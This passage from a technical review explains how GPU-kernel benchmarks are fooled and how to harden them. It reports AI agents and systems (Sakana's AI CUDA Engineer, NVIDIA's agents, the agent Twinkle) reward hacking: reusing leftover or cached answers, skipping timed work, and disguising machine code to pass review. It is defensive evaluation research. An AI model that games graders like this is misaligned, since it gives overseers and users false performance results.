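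The fault could be more common than one discarded result suggests. METR's staff noticed it because the speed was implausible, but a candidate that inherited only part of its answer could have had an ordinary running time. METR also removed 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, because it couldn't measure their speed reliably. It dropped or changed tasks whose outputs hardly varied with the inputs, because a saved answer from one trial could pass the next.

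*Reward hacking in LLM-generated kernels* (2026), from the startup Wafer, describes a later case. Wafer's agent wrote a kernel for a KernelBench task that ends in a softmax, an operation that turns numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. The kernel appeared to run 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch, but it was reading garbage data. It passed Wafer's checks until the company added a determinism guard, which checks that the same call gives the same result each time.

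The softmax may help explain how garbage could pass. Its outputs add up to 1, so 1,000 of them average 0.001, well within the absolute error of 0.01 that KernelBench allowed when METR used it. A determinism guard is less useful against an inherited answer, because if the harness reruns the reference before each call, the candidate can inherit the same correct answer every time and look consistent.

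### Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer"

Six days after METR's post, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing fast GPU code. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs.) *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250. It also reported speedups of at least 50x for a few operations.

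Sakana AI's announcement emphasized the highest speedups it claimed, 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Halfacree also reported in the original article that the company had already thrown out some early results because the system had cheated by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run. So the company knew about this kind of fault before the announcement but had not removed every exploit.

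The system's search method could spread an exploit from one round to the next. Language models generated kernels, the harness tested them, and the next round's prompt could include up to five that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel that exploited a flaw in the harness would appear correct and extremely fast, so it would be listed last, as the apparent best example.

A user of the social network X, @main_horse, soon tested the kernels and helped identify a memory exploit in the evaluation code. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that a user's test found a threefold slowdown. It also quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, who wrote that the original code was wrong in a subtle way. The article describes the claims as being about training AI models, but Lange, Prasad and colleagues had tested only the forward computations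 that produce a model's output.

Sakana AI apologized in a statement that Halfacree added to the article on February 24. The company said the system had used the memory exploit to avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases" and could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The amended paper reports the memory exploit in "a small percentage of cases", but neither the statement nor the paper's limitations section gives a count.

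The early results that reused PyTorch's output closely match the leftover-output route. The later statement is less specific about how the exploit worked, so it doesn't show that every affected kernel got its answer from freed memory. Lange, Prasad and colleagues write that they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs. As in the matrix example, this kind of check can miss a leftover answer if the reference runs first on each new input.

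The paper's median speedups held up better than its largest ones. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results pointed to gains of 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Both of the paper's original medians fall within that range. A few false passes can fill a list of the largest speedups while barely changing the median.

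### What changed with robust-kbench

In September 2025 the same six researchers published a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests kernels with several input sizes, starting weights and random seeds, and allows an error of only 0.00001. The new paper's abstract has replaced the original claims on Sakana AI's announcement page.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) also ran a revised version of their system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell by more than half, to 1.49, when they excluded tasks they considered flawed.

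The excluded tasks had inefficient references, outputs close to zero, or outputs that barely changed with the inputs, so this drop should not be attributed to leftover memory. One such task was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has nonzero numbers only along its diagonal. The kernel scaled each row of the other matrix, which is correct for any input, and ran 51 times as fast as the PyTorch reference because the reference did the job inefficiently. In another task, the kernel achieved a speedup of 124 by hardcoding the softmax of a single number, which is always 1.

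Neither kernel needed anything from an earlier run. The February paper's two examples of speedups of 50x or more were also diagonal matrix multiplication and fused 3D convolutions, and the kernel with the hardcoded softmax comes from a fused 3D convolution task. So at least part of the original headline figure probably came from weak tasks, which would have given the same speedups even if every run had started on a clean machine.

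## Leaderboard cases in which answers were stored before timing began

A candidate can also get a false speedup by computing and saving its own answers during the untimed calls, then looking them up when the timed calls repeat the same inputs. The most fully explained case comes from GPU MODE, a community that runs public leaderboards for GPU programs.

### The 1.203-millisecond eigensolver

In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, Twinkle explains how a submission reached first place without solving anything while the timer was running. Twinkle is an AI agent that works for Matt Suiche, the founder of OnDB, whose blog published the account on July 13, 2026.

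The challenge was to compute eigendecompositions on an NVIDIA B200, a data center GPU. For a symmetric matrix A, this means finding the directions in which the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and by how much. The submission returns the directions as the columns of a matrix Q and the factors as a sorted list L. The checker then tests three equations, where diag(L) is a matrix with L along its diagonal and I is the identity matrix:

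AQ = Q diag(L), A = Q diag(L) Qᵀ, QᵀQ = I

These equations compare the answer directly with the input, so there is no reference output that a candidate could reuse. The score is the geometric mean of the running times on 13 workloads, which range from twenty 32 by 32 matrices to eight 2,048 by 2,048 matrices.

Twinkle spent days on a real solver. Its best fully validated run scored 29.932 milliseconds, just outside the top twenty. Progress was slow. One improvement cut a workload from about 120 milliseconds to about 113, but lowered the overall score by less than 1%. Then Twinkle tried storing the answers, and the score fell to 1.203 milliseconds, compared with 7.100 milliseconds for second place.

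In simplified form, the harness did the following for each workload:

1. It generated a fixed list of inputs.
2. It called the submission on copies of those inputs, without timing it, and checked the answers.
3. It cleared the L2 cache, started the timer, called the submission on the original inputs in the same process, and stopped the timer.
4. It checked the answers again, then repeated steps 3 and 4 with the same inputs.

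The submission made a fingerprint of each input from its shape and 256 evenly spaced values. In step 2 the fingerprint was new, so the submission ran a real eigensolver and saved Q and L in a dictionary that lasted as long as the process. In step 3 the fingerprint matched, so the submission returned the saved result. Its storage limit was about 900 MiB. The eigenvectors for a batch of 640 matrices, each 512 by 512, take 640 MiB, so even a large workload fit. Computing the fingerprint and looking it up took most of the remaining 1.203 milliseconds.

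### Why the checks passed

Clearing the L2 cache removes only temporary copies of data stored in the GPU's main memory. The saved eigenvectors were in main memory, and the dictionary that pointed to them was in the computer's ordinary memory, so both remained. Because the submission returned the eigenvectors without reading them, a cold cache also barely slowed it down.

The stored answers passed the numerical checks because they were correct. If Q and L solve the equations for a matrix, they do so no matter when the submission computed them. The harness also checked the outputs of the timed calls, which catches a submission that returns wrong answers once timing begins. With repeated inputs, a stricter tolerance or a fourth equation would not have caught the stored answers.

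The stored answers could still be wrong for other inputs. The fingerprint uses only 256 values from a batch of 640 matrices, so at least 384 of the matrices don't affect it. If someone replaced only those matrices, the submission would return the old eigenvectors for the new ones. The checker would reject that answer, but the leaderboard never changed only part of a batch, and a completely new random batch would almost certainly get a different fingerprint. The danger is greatest in an application that updates some of its data between calls.

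One of Twinkle's suggested tests exploits this weakness by changing values that the fingerprint doesn't sample. It would not catch a submission that fingerprinted every value, which could still save nearly all the time. According to Lin and colleagues' figures, a B200 can read 8 terabytes of memory per second, so reading all 640 MiB takes at least 0.08 milliseconds. Twinkle's genuine solver needed 107 milliseconds for a dense batch of that size.

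### How much one case can establish

There is little doubt about the mechanism, because Twinkle wrote the submission and explains it even though doing so hurts its own ranking. METR's staff, by contrast, had to infer from an implausible speed that a model's kernel had picked up a leftover answer. The post also shows that the harness accepted the trick, at least until the entry disappeared from the ranking. Suiche's remaining entry was in 27th place at 39.976 milliseconds.

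The comparison between 1.203 and 29.932 milliseconds was not a controlled experiment. Twinkle recommends timing a submission in both a fresh process and a reused one, but doesn't report those timings for the stored-answer version. Twinkle also couldn't establish how common the practice was, having seen only the filenames of the rival entries and not their source code.

A surprising speed would not have settled the question of stored answers for those rivals either. In one workload, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to +1 or −1. Twinkle's genuine solver used this pattern, with no stored answers, to finish in 8.39 milliseconds, more than 12 times faster than a general method, which took well over 100 milliseconds.

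The genuine solver also kept some state between calls. It created its connection to NVIDIA's solver library once and reused working memory for batches of the same size. A rule against keeping any state would forbid this ordinary engineering. The first-place entry differed because its stored data depended on the values in the matrices. Storing such data can be legitimate in a service that gets the same query repeatedly, but this leaderboard was meant to compare how fast submissions solve the problem.

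### How often NVIDIA's agents did it

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on the 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench and rejected 589 submissions for reward hacking. That was 14.5% of the total, which implies about 4,060 submissions. In 67 of the rejected submissions (1.6% of all submissions), the candidate saved a correct output during the correctness check and returned it during timing. The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was to calculate in a less precise number format than the task required.

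The 67 cases are the ones that NVIDIA's checks caught. Any exploit the checks missed would have looked valid, and agents in each new round could start from valid submissions from earlier rounds, so a missed exploit could have spread to later submissions. The rate also comes from one set of agents working under one set of rules, and agents might exploit a different harness more or less often.

Some of NVIDIA's agents stored results by memory address. PyTorch can report the address at which an input begins, and the candidate saves its result under that number. If the timing loop passes the same input at the same address, the candidate finds the saved result without reading the data. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) traces this trick to earlier public reports about METR's benchmark RE-Bench and CUDA-L1, a system for optimizing CUDA code. Other agents wrote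 candidates that did not use the address, but did the work until the first successful check and skipped it afterwards.

### Addresses and contents

NVIDIA's harness, SOL-ExecBench, copies the inputs before every timed call. Their address may still not change, because PyTorch can put each new copy in the memory block the previous copy just freed. The harness therefore uses its own allocator, which shifts the address by 256 bytes on every iteration. It also runs several correctness trials with different random inputs to catch candidates that stop working after one success.

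Whether these defenses work depends on how a candidate decides to return a stored answer:

| The candidate returns a stored answer when | Same contents at a new address | New contents at the same address |
|---|---|---|
| The address matches | It has to compute the answer | It returns a wrong answer |
| The contents match | It returns the right answer | It has to compute the answer |
| It has already passed a check | It returns the right answer | It returns a wrong answer |

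The harness can detect a wrong answer only if it checks the call that returned it. A candidate that counts its calls could compute its answers properly during all the correctness trials and skip the work afterwards.

Twinkle's submission recognized inputs by a fingerprint of their contents, which matched from the first timed repetition. The fingerprint would also have matched if a matrix had been moved by 256 bytes, since its values would be the same. A submission that recognized inputs by memory address could have missed on the first timed repetition, because the GPU MODE harness had given the untimed calls copies of the inputs. It could then have saved that result and reused it on later repetitions, which passed the original inputs again.

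SOL-ExecBench relies on a language model to catch this kind of storage by reading each submission's code before it runs. Lin and colleagues also have people review any solution that might become a new scoring baseline. Reading the code can work well when the dictionary is easy to see, as it was in Twinkle's submission. But Twinkle points out that a program can also keep state in compiled extensions, files, shared memory or GPU buffers. Lin and colleagues also found submissions that contained machine code disguised as text, which got around any review of the source.

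Matching by contents takes longer than matching by address because the candidate has to read at least part of the input on every call. Stored answers therefore pose the greatest risk in tasks with long calculations. For a task such as adding 1 to every number, reading the whole input is already a large part of the work. Even in the eigendecomposition challenge, Twinkle's genuine solver took only 0.103 milliseconds on the smallest workload, so a 1.2-millisecond lookup there would have been slower than solving the problem.

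### Repairs on other leaderboards

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a system that repairs a benchmark's grader each time an AI agent successfully attacks it. On one GPU task, the attacker gave correct results in the initial checks and then returned zeros during timing. After a repair made the grader check outputs during timing as well, the attacker computed a correct result once and kept returning it, which worked because the timed calls all used the same input. The next repair supplied a new input for every warm-up and timed call, and the attacker's next three attempts failed.

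The success was limited to that attacker. A separate evaluation with Anthropic's Opus model found that a candidate could move the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't record it. The final harness was therefore not secure in general, although this exploit doesn't involve earlier runs.

Repeated inputs caused the same problem in FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark of GPU code for running language models. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that a kernel could return stored outputs after the first iteration and still pass. In response, the researchers told every agent in its initial prompt not to store results or reuse buffers between iterations. This may change what their own agents write, but the harness would still accept such a kernel from anyone else.

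GPU MODE had repaired a similar fault three months before Twinkle's post. *Fix Princeton cross-entropy replay exploit via phase-specific inputs* (Ammaar-Alam, 2026) describes a task that times the forward calculation, the backward calculation and the two combined. The harness used the same inputs for warm-up and all three measurements, but ranked submissions only by their median time on the combined calculation. A submission could therefore save its answers during the unranked measurements and return them during the ranked one.

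The fix, which GPU MODE accepted on April 8, gives each phase its own inputs and each combined call a new set. It generates them from private random seeds, outside the timed period. Ammaar-Alam wrote that an AI coding tool had produced the whole change and asked the maintainers to check it carefully. The fix changed only that task's evaluation file, which may help explain why the eigendecomposition leaderboard had the same weakness in July.

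### Second trials and whole models

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for code that runs on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It covers 53 operations, each with 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, and starts a new process for each operation. The hidden cases stop a programmer from writing the answers into the code beforehand, but a candidate can still save an answer once the harness has given it the hidden input. That answer can remain available to later calls for the same operation because they run in the same process.

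CANN Bench has an optional second trial aimed more directly at stored answers. After a candidate passes the first trial, the harness generates new inputs, adds 0.01 to every floating-point input in case the random seed was the same, and runs both the reference and the candidate again. This catches candidates that store answers by address or stop computing after the first call. A candidate that looks up stored answers by the contents of the input would pass both trials, because it would compute the correct answer for each new input. It would save time only if a later timed call repeated an input. The leaderboard runs only one trial by default, so this test doesn't catch even the simpler exploits unless someone turns it on.

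*RealisticTritonBench* runs each kernel inside a working language model and tests whether the model still does as well on standard tasks. A separate program times the response from request to delivery. The paper argues from this design that reusing old results would soon make the model inaccurate, which is plausible but was not tested with a kernel that stores answers.

One result suggests that the accuracy test is sensitive to small errors. A generated kernel passed every unit test, but its tiny rounding differences built up over many layers and steps and lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A stored result returned for a different input would usually be much further from the right value. A kernel that reuses a result only when the input's contents match exactly wouldn't harm accuracy, but it would rarely save time because inputs rarely repeat in a running model.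 Stored answers could save time if a speed test sent the same prompt several times and the model gave the same reply.

Testing whole models takes more work and makes small gains harder to see. The developers examined about 2,000 code changes by hand to get 31 tasks. If a kernel accounts for 5% of a model's running time, making it twice as fast speeds up the whole model by only about 2.6%. The benchmark's speed measurements vary by about 1% from run to run.

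### The fresh-input rule

Twinkle proposes a rule for harnesses that test kernels on their own: each timed input must be new to the submission and must not be reused in a later timed call. Both requirements are necessary. If the harness kept its timed inputs secret but repeated them, the first timed call would store answers that every later call could reuse. Under the full rule, a lookup that correctly compares input contents never finds a match, and a lookup that matches by address returns a wrong answer, which the harness can catch by checking each output.

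Using a new input for each timed call takes more memory or time. A harness would need 62.5 GiB to prepare 100 inputs of 640 MiB in advance, which fits on a B200 with 192 GB. In the study of repeated attacks and repairs, each input took about 8 GiB, so 100 would need 800 GiB. That study's harness generates and releases the inputs one at a time, which reduces memory use but adds a pause between timed calls. A harness that compares outputs with a reference also has to run the reference on every new input. The eigendecomposition harness already checked each answer directly, so most of its extra work would be generating matrices.

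New inputs also add some noise to comparisons, because a solver that adapts to its input runs faster on some matrices than on others. Ammaar-Alam's fix gives the baseline and the submission the same seeds, so both run on the same inputs. Entries to a public leaderboard arrive weeks apart, and reusing the seeds for all of them would give people more chances to learn the inputs.

Twinkle also suggests starting a new process for every timed call, which would clear the dictionary even if the inputs stayed the same. However, one of its experimental kernels took more than two minutes to compile. At that rate, compilation for 100 timed calls in separate processes would take over three hours. The harness could save the compiled code on disk between processes, but a submission could also store answers on a shared disk and read them in later calls.

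Changing the inputs doesn't stop a stored answer from passing when the correct answer hardly depends on them, so METR dropped or changed such tasks in its copy of KernelBench. It kept some by varying the model weights, but its filters, including those for outputs that were too small or too uniform, removed 45 of the 250 tasks.

Harnesses that can't supply new inputs can check for signs of stored answers instead. The audit checklist in *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write GPU code for scientific computing, suggests calling the candidate twice with different inputs. This exposes a candidate that returns an old answer regardless of its input. If the candidate finds stored answers by matching the input's contents, the auditor has to compare how long it takes on new and repeated inputs, as the industry benchmark MLPerf does in its test for caching. A slow first call is weaker evidence,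 because genuine programs often compile code or set up libraries on their first call.

### Work postponed to a later call

*Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing* (nataliakokoromyti, February 2026) describes a submission to another GPU MODE contest that got around the timer without needing old answers. The task was a set of matrix multiplications, and the harness timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. In one call, the submission did the work for all 15 in a single GPU launch, and the other 14 calls returned without computing anything.

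Kernelboard (2026), GPU MODE's leaderboard site, published measurements of the effect. In the most extreme of four test cases, one ordinary call took 18.75 microseconds. The combined launch took 72.51 microseconds, which the harness reported as 4.83 per call, a false speedup of 3.88 times. In two other cases, the false speedups were 1.70 and 2.52 times. The submission turned the trick off in the fourth case, where the matrices were too large for combining them to help. Some of the saving was real, since each launch has a fixed startup time of about 19.5 microseconds and the combined launch incurred it only once, but the contest was meant to measure separate calls.

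Another proposal was to copy and shuffle the inputs, but the submission could recognize the new copies by shape, collect them and still launch once. Changing their contents would not have stopped it either, because it did multiply the matrices it received, but later than it should have. To prevent this, a harness has to ensure that each output is complete when its call returns.

nataliakokoromyti proposed waiting for the GPU after every call and checking each result. A commenter, G-structure, found that this raised the measured time of a legitimate kernel from about 23 microseconds to 266, so that most of the score would reflect the waiting. G-structure suggested taking a fingerprint of a few outputs as soon as their calls return and comparing it with a second one at the end. If an output has changed, the submission filled it in late. This caught the exploit in G-structure's tests and raised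 the measured time to only 26.6 microseconds, but it assumes that the submission does all its work on the stream that the harness is watching.

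## Experiments on execution order, warm caches and shared servers

Accidental effects of one run on another are easier to study than deliberate exploits because an experimenter can change one condition, such as the order of two programs, and measure the difference.

### Warm caches

All of a GPU's processing units share its L2 cache. If the reference implementation has just read a matrix, part of that matrix may still be in the cache when the candidate runs, so the candidate may finish sooner without being any better.

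Menlo's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately* includes an example from a team that writes kernels for running language models. One matrix multiplication appeared to run faster than the highest speed the team had observed. The team had forgotten to clear the L2 cache, and after they cleared it, every result fell below that speed.

The impossible result came from multiplying a two-row matrix by a much larger one. This multiplication does little arithmetic for each number it reads, so it spends most of its time moving data, which is where a warm cache helps most. The same kind of check works on other hardware. At 8 terabytes per second, a B200 needs at least 8.4 microseconds to read a 64 MiB matrix from main memory. If a kernel has to read the whole matrix but appears to finish in five microseconds, either some of the data came from the cache or the timer is wrong.

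A harness can flush the cache by writing zeros to a buffer, as NVIDIA's does. The buffer should be at least as large as the L2 cache, and the harness has to overwrite it before every timed call, or each call will warm the cache for the next.

Giving both programs the same number of warm-up calls removes much of the advantage of going second, because both then start warm. But a program whose data fit in the cache still gains more from warming up than one whose data don't. Menlo also argues that a cold cache is more realistic, since a working model runs many other kernels between calls to the same one.

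Flushing the cache doesn't reset the GPU's clock speed. Menlo's profiler timed the same code at 575 microseconds in a run at 2.14 GHz and 544 microseconds in a run at 2.28 GHz. Adjusting the second time to the slower clock gives about 580 microseconds, so the clock explains most of the difference. GPUs slow down when they get too hot, so a heavy run could also slow the one after it. Lin and colleagues lock the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz, which helps when comparing two kernels. Menlo chose not to lock its GPU to the base speed because users' GPUs often run faster than that.

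### A compiler that moved the process

A kernel's measured time also depends on the CPU that launches it. In *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, Arellano describes an order effect in one of Wafer's benchmarks. The harness timed the reference, compiled the candidate and then timed the candidate. During compilation, which took about 30 seconds, Linux moved the process to a different CPU core. The data needed to launch kernels was in the old core's cache, so the new core had to fetch it from main memory.

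In one test, the reference took 16.39 microseconds. The candidate took 23.64 with no warm-up calls and 18.45 after ten. Skipping the warm-up therefore made the candidate look 44% slower than the reference instead of 13% slower. Arellano writes that the candidate was really 12% faster, but in the post's own timings it was slower with or without warm-up.

Arellano then pinned the process, which means telling the operating system to keep it on one core, and compared the candidate's times:

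| Warm-up calls | Core not pinned | Core pinned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.07 µs | 19.34 µs |
| 100 | 18.49 µs | 18.46 µs |
| 500 | 18.48 µs | 18.47 µs |

The harness compiled the candidate in both conditions, which suggests that the change of core, not compilation, caused the difference in the first row. The size of the effect is much less certain. Without pinning or warm-up, the candidate took 36.07 microseconds in this test, 23.64 in the earlier one and 19.20 in a third, in which the harness had compiled two programs. Arellano gives no measure of how much such timings vary.

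The published results were probably unaffected, because the benchmark already made 500 warm-up calls and ten were enough in these tests. Wafer still pinned the core and raised the default to 5,000 calls. The problem mainly affects very short kernels, because the extra 5.19 microseconds in the first test would add only about 0.1% to the runtime of a 4-millisecond kernel.

### Setup details that change measured speed

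Computer scientists found errors like this well before language models wrote kernels. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether a compiler's O3 setting produces faster programs than its O2 setting, using 12 C programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite. They varied the order in which the linker joins the compiled files and the total size of the environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to each program. Neither should affect which setting produces faster programs.

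For the program lbm, O3 appeared to cause anything from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup, depending only on the size of the environment variables. Linux loads these variables into memory next to the stack, where a program keeps its local variables. Adding a few bytes shifts the stack and changes how its contents line up with the processor's internal buffers. To test this explanation, the researchers fixed the stack's starting address. The size of the environment variables then affected only the result for perlbench, which copies the variables to another part of memory.

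Repeating a measurement doesn't reveal this kind of bias. Each setup gave consistent times over five runs, so the confidence intervals were narrow even when the conclusion was wrong. Averaging over the 12 programs didn't remove the bias, since the average speedup still varied by 7% across 66 setups. The median speedup in the papers that Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed was 10%, so a bias of this size could account for much of a typical published gain.

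The researchers changed these details on purpose, but an earlier run could change them by accident, for example by leaving an environment variable set in the shell that starts the next run.

Their main remedy was to measure each program under many setups. They tested perlbench under 484 setups, combining 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, and found that O3 made it about 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3 percentage points. This remedy works only for details that the experimenter thinks to vary.

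### Alternating and random orders

Conditions on a shared machine can also drift while an experiment is running. *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments* (Abedi and Brecht, 2017) tested how well different execution orders handle this drift. Abedi and Brecht took a month of hourly benchmark results from Amazon's cloud and assigned them to two identical imaginary systems, A and B, so any significant difference between the systems had to be false.

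A and B were identical systems, but when 20 trials of A ran before 20 trials of B, their 95% confidence intervals failed to overlap in 4% to 15% of comparisons on 12 of the 14 datasets. In the worst case, one seemed 37.8% better than the other. Alternating A and B helped, but it failed on a dataset where performance rose and fell in step with the trials, so one system kept getting the worse conditions. Shuffling the order within each round removed the false differences on that dataset too.

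Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner used the same approach, running old and new versions of software on the same cloud machines in random order, and could reliably detect slowdowns of 10% or less. *Efficiently Detecting Performance Changes in FaaS Application Releases* (Grambow, Dockenfuß and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method for small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand.

The work above deals with drift that neither system causes. In Abedi and Brecht's test, A could not affect B because both were labels on existing data. Randomizing the order of runs does not cancel carry-over if one system leaves more state behind than the other, so a harness still has to flush the cache and reset its state between runs.

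In *Duet Benchmarking*, Bulej, Horký and colleagues run the two programs being compared at the same time, so neither goes first and a disturbance on the machine affects both. On one set of test programs, this improved accuracy by a factor of about five on average, and on another by a factor of 37. The method is less suitable for comparing GPU kernels, because two kernels on one GPU would compete for the same L2 cache and memory.

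### Crashes that spread to later kernels

One faulty kernel can make the next one fail. A process keeps its working state on the GPU in a CUDA context. If a kernel reads from an invalid address, the context breaks, and every later CUDA call in that process returns the same error. The only way to recover is to end the process and start a new one. The CPU also doesn't wait for each kernel to finish, so the error may first appear during a later call, and a carelessly written harness will attribute it to the wrong kernel.

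Memory can cause similar failures without a crash. Earlier kernels may leave free GPU memory in pieces too small for the next kernel to use. PyTorch's caching allocator also keeps freed memory, so candidates that don't use PyTorch can't use it. According to Lin and colleagues, this can disadvantage these candidates on tasks that need more than half of the GPU's memory.

Chong's *Painless, Reproducible Evaluation of LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a large test of isolation by Union.ai, which sells software for running such jobs. The company took 1,000 kernels labeled as failures from a public dataset of 544,000 and ran each in its own process. Of these, 259 passed, 683 compiled but gave wrong results, and 58 did not compile.

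The experiment can't establish that broken contexts caused a quarter of the failures, because the hardware, software and evaluation method may all have differed from the original ones. Chong says the company can't identify the cause because the original benchmarking code is not public. To isolate the effect of sharing a process, someone would have to run the same kernels on the same machine twice, once in a shared process and once in separate ones.

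Some of the new results could be wrong too. The test allowed an absolute error of 0.01, as KernelBench once did, and ran the reference and the candidate on the same inputs, so a few of the 259 kernels might have passed without being correct. Chong calls the other 741 "genuinely broken", but some of them failed because they exceeded the GPU's on-chip memory limit. That limit varies between GPUs, so some of these kernels might work on a different one.

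Even so, a separate process for each submission is a sensible precaution, since a broken context disappears when its process ends. In Union.ai's test, two kernels crashed their sandboxes, and the remaining evaluations continued. NVIDIA's harness replaces a failed process and stops any submission that runs for more than 300 seconds. It also prepares the reference outputs separately and sends them to the process that runs the candidate.

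Evaluating kernels in new processes takes a moderate amount of GPU time. Union.ai evaluated its 1,000 kernels in an hour on four GPUs, or about 14 GPU-seconds each. However, a new process doesn't cool the GPU or delete files.

Wrong failure labels can also affect more than a leaderboard, because developers train models on such datasets. Chong points out that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid code that works.

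### Other requests on a model server

An agent run can have its own container and still share a language model with other runs. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch to make better use of the GPU. The same prompt often gets different replies even with greedy decoding, which should prevent this because the model always picks the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score.

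In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to changes in server load. Willison (2025) quotes its main finding, that the load changes unpredictably and the batch size changes with it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

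The effect on a reply builds up in steps:

1. Another run sends a request, and the server puts it in the same batch.
2. The GPU kernels choose a different order of addition for the new batch size.
3. The scores of the possible next tokens change very slightly.
4. If two tokens were almost tied, the other one now wins.
5. The model continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply can change.

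Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different replies to one prompt with ordinary kernels, but only one with kernels that always add numbers in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested the same remedy in SGLang, a program for serving language models. Over 50 trials with prompts of different lengths in random batches, the ordinary version produced as many as 18 different outputs for one kind of prompt, while the modified version produced one. Fixing the order made the server 34% slower on average, compared with 62% in Thinking Machines Lab's first version. LMSYS recommends the modified version mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

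These tests show that the route exists, but the number of different replies depends heavily on the prompt. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) sent one prompt to a small Qwen model alone and in several kinds of batch. In the first test, the reply in a batch of eight changed at the 58th token. It did not change in any of five repeats.

The number and type of GPUs can also change a greedy reply, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Two laboratories could therefore get different answers even if neither server had any other users.

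### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can accept from one batch, so one request can affect another much more directly.

Suppose a batch has two tokens from each of two requests, and two experts can accept two tokens each. If both tokens from the first request go to expert 1, it is full, and the second request's tokens can't go there even if the router scores expert 1 highest for them. If the first request had been different, they might have gone to expert 1.

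*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) used this effect in an attack that searches for inputs to fill the experts another request needs, so that the model answers that request wrongly. The attack works only on systems that limit how many tokens each expert can process. The last request in a batch is the most vulnerable. When the researchers always put the target first, their attack no longer caused an error, although other requests can still affect the first one if each token goes to more than one expert. Kernels that always add numbers in the same order would not prevent the attack, because it doesn't depend on rounding.

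It is less clear whether mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to their batch in ordinary use. In Verma's repeated tests, a mixture-of-experts model from Qwen and a conventional 14-billion-parameter Qwen model each gave two different replies to a prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, gave 3.8 on average. The models also differed in size and design, and Verma did not record which experts processed each token.

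### Cached prompts

Prompt caching, which servers apply to requests that begin the same way, doesn't reuse replies but can still change them.

Verma tested three models on 1,000 GSM8K math problems each, with prompt caching on and off. Caching changed the wording of 34% to 47% of the replies. In a separate experiment, repeating a test with identical settings changed fewer than 1% of replies, so ordinary noise probably explains little of the difference.

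The cache barely changed the average scores. For Qwen3-8B, about 15 of the 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and about 14 from wrong to right, for a net loss of 0.1 percentage points. The largest average change for any model was a gain of 0.9 points, less than the variation between groups of questions. But an analyst who compares two runs question by question could mistake the changed answers for differences in ability.

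Verma's experiment compares a server that uses the cache with one that doesn't. It does not measure how much a reply depends on which requests came earlier. Measuring that would require comparing an empty cache with a full one on the same server.

The cache has a clearer effect on speed. When 40 requests began with the same 3,000 or so tokens, the cache cut the average time per request by a factor of 5.4 to 8.3. In an agent benchmark with a strict time limit, runs that start after the cache has filled could therefore get more done.

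### Stored replies and scores

Saving a finished reply or its score removes the variation between repeats, but every repeat then shares the good or bad luck of the first result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the versions that score well. Within each run, the harness scored each combination of instruction and question once and saved the result.

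The same starting instruction got different scores in different runs. On two sets of classification questions, at most 1.5% of results changed between any two runs. On GSM8K, where the model writes longer replies, up to 9.8% changed, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. The paper links these differences to the mix of requests on the server, which was under heavy and uneven load.

The researchers later rescored the GSM8K instructions three times without using saved results, sending all the requests in one batch each time. The starting instruction scored 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3%, so some variation remained even with a single batch. The study's main comparison hardly changed: the gap between two of its methods went from 5.75 points to 5.6.

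Saved scores make comparisons within a run consistent, since an unchanged instruction can't gain or lose points by chance. But an instruction that scored high by luck the first time keeps its inflated score for the rest of the run, which matters in a system that keeps the highest-scoring instructions. Ten copies of one saved reply have a design effect of 10, so they contain no more information than a single reply. A harness has to request new replies to estimate how much a score varies.

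### The size of infrastructure effects

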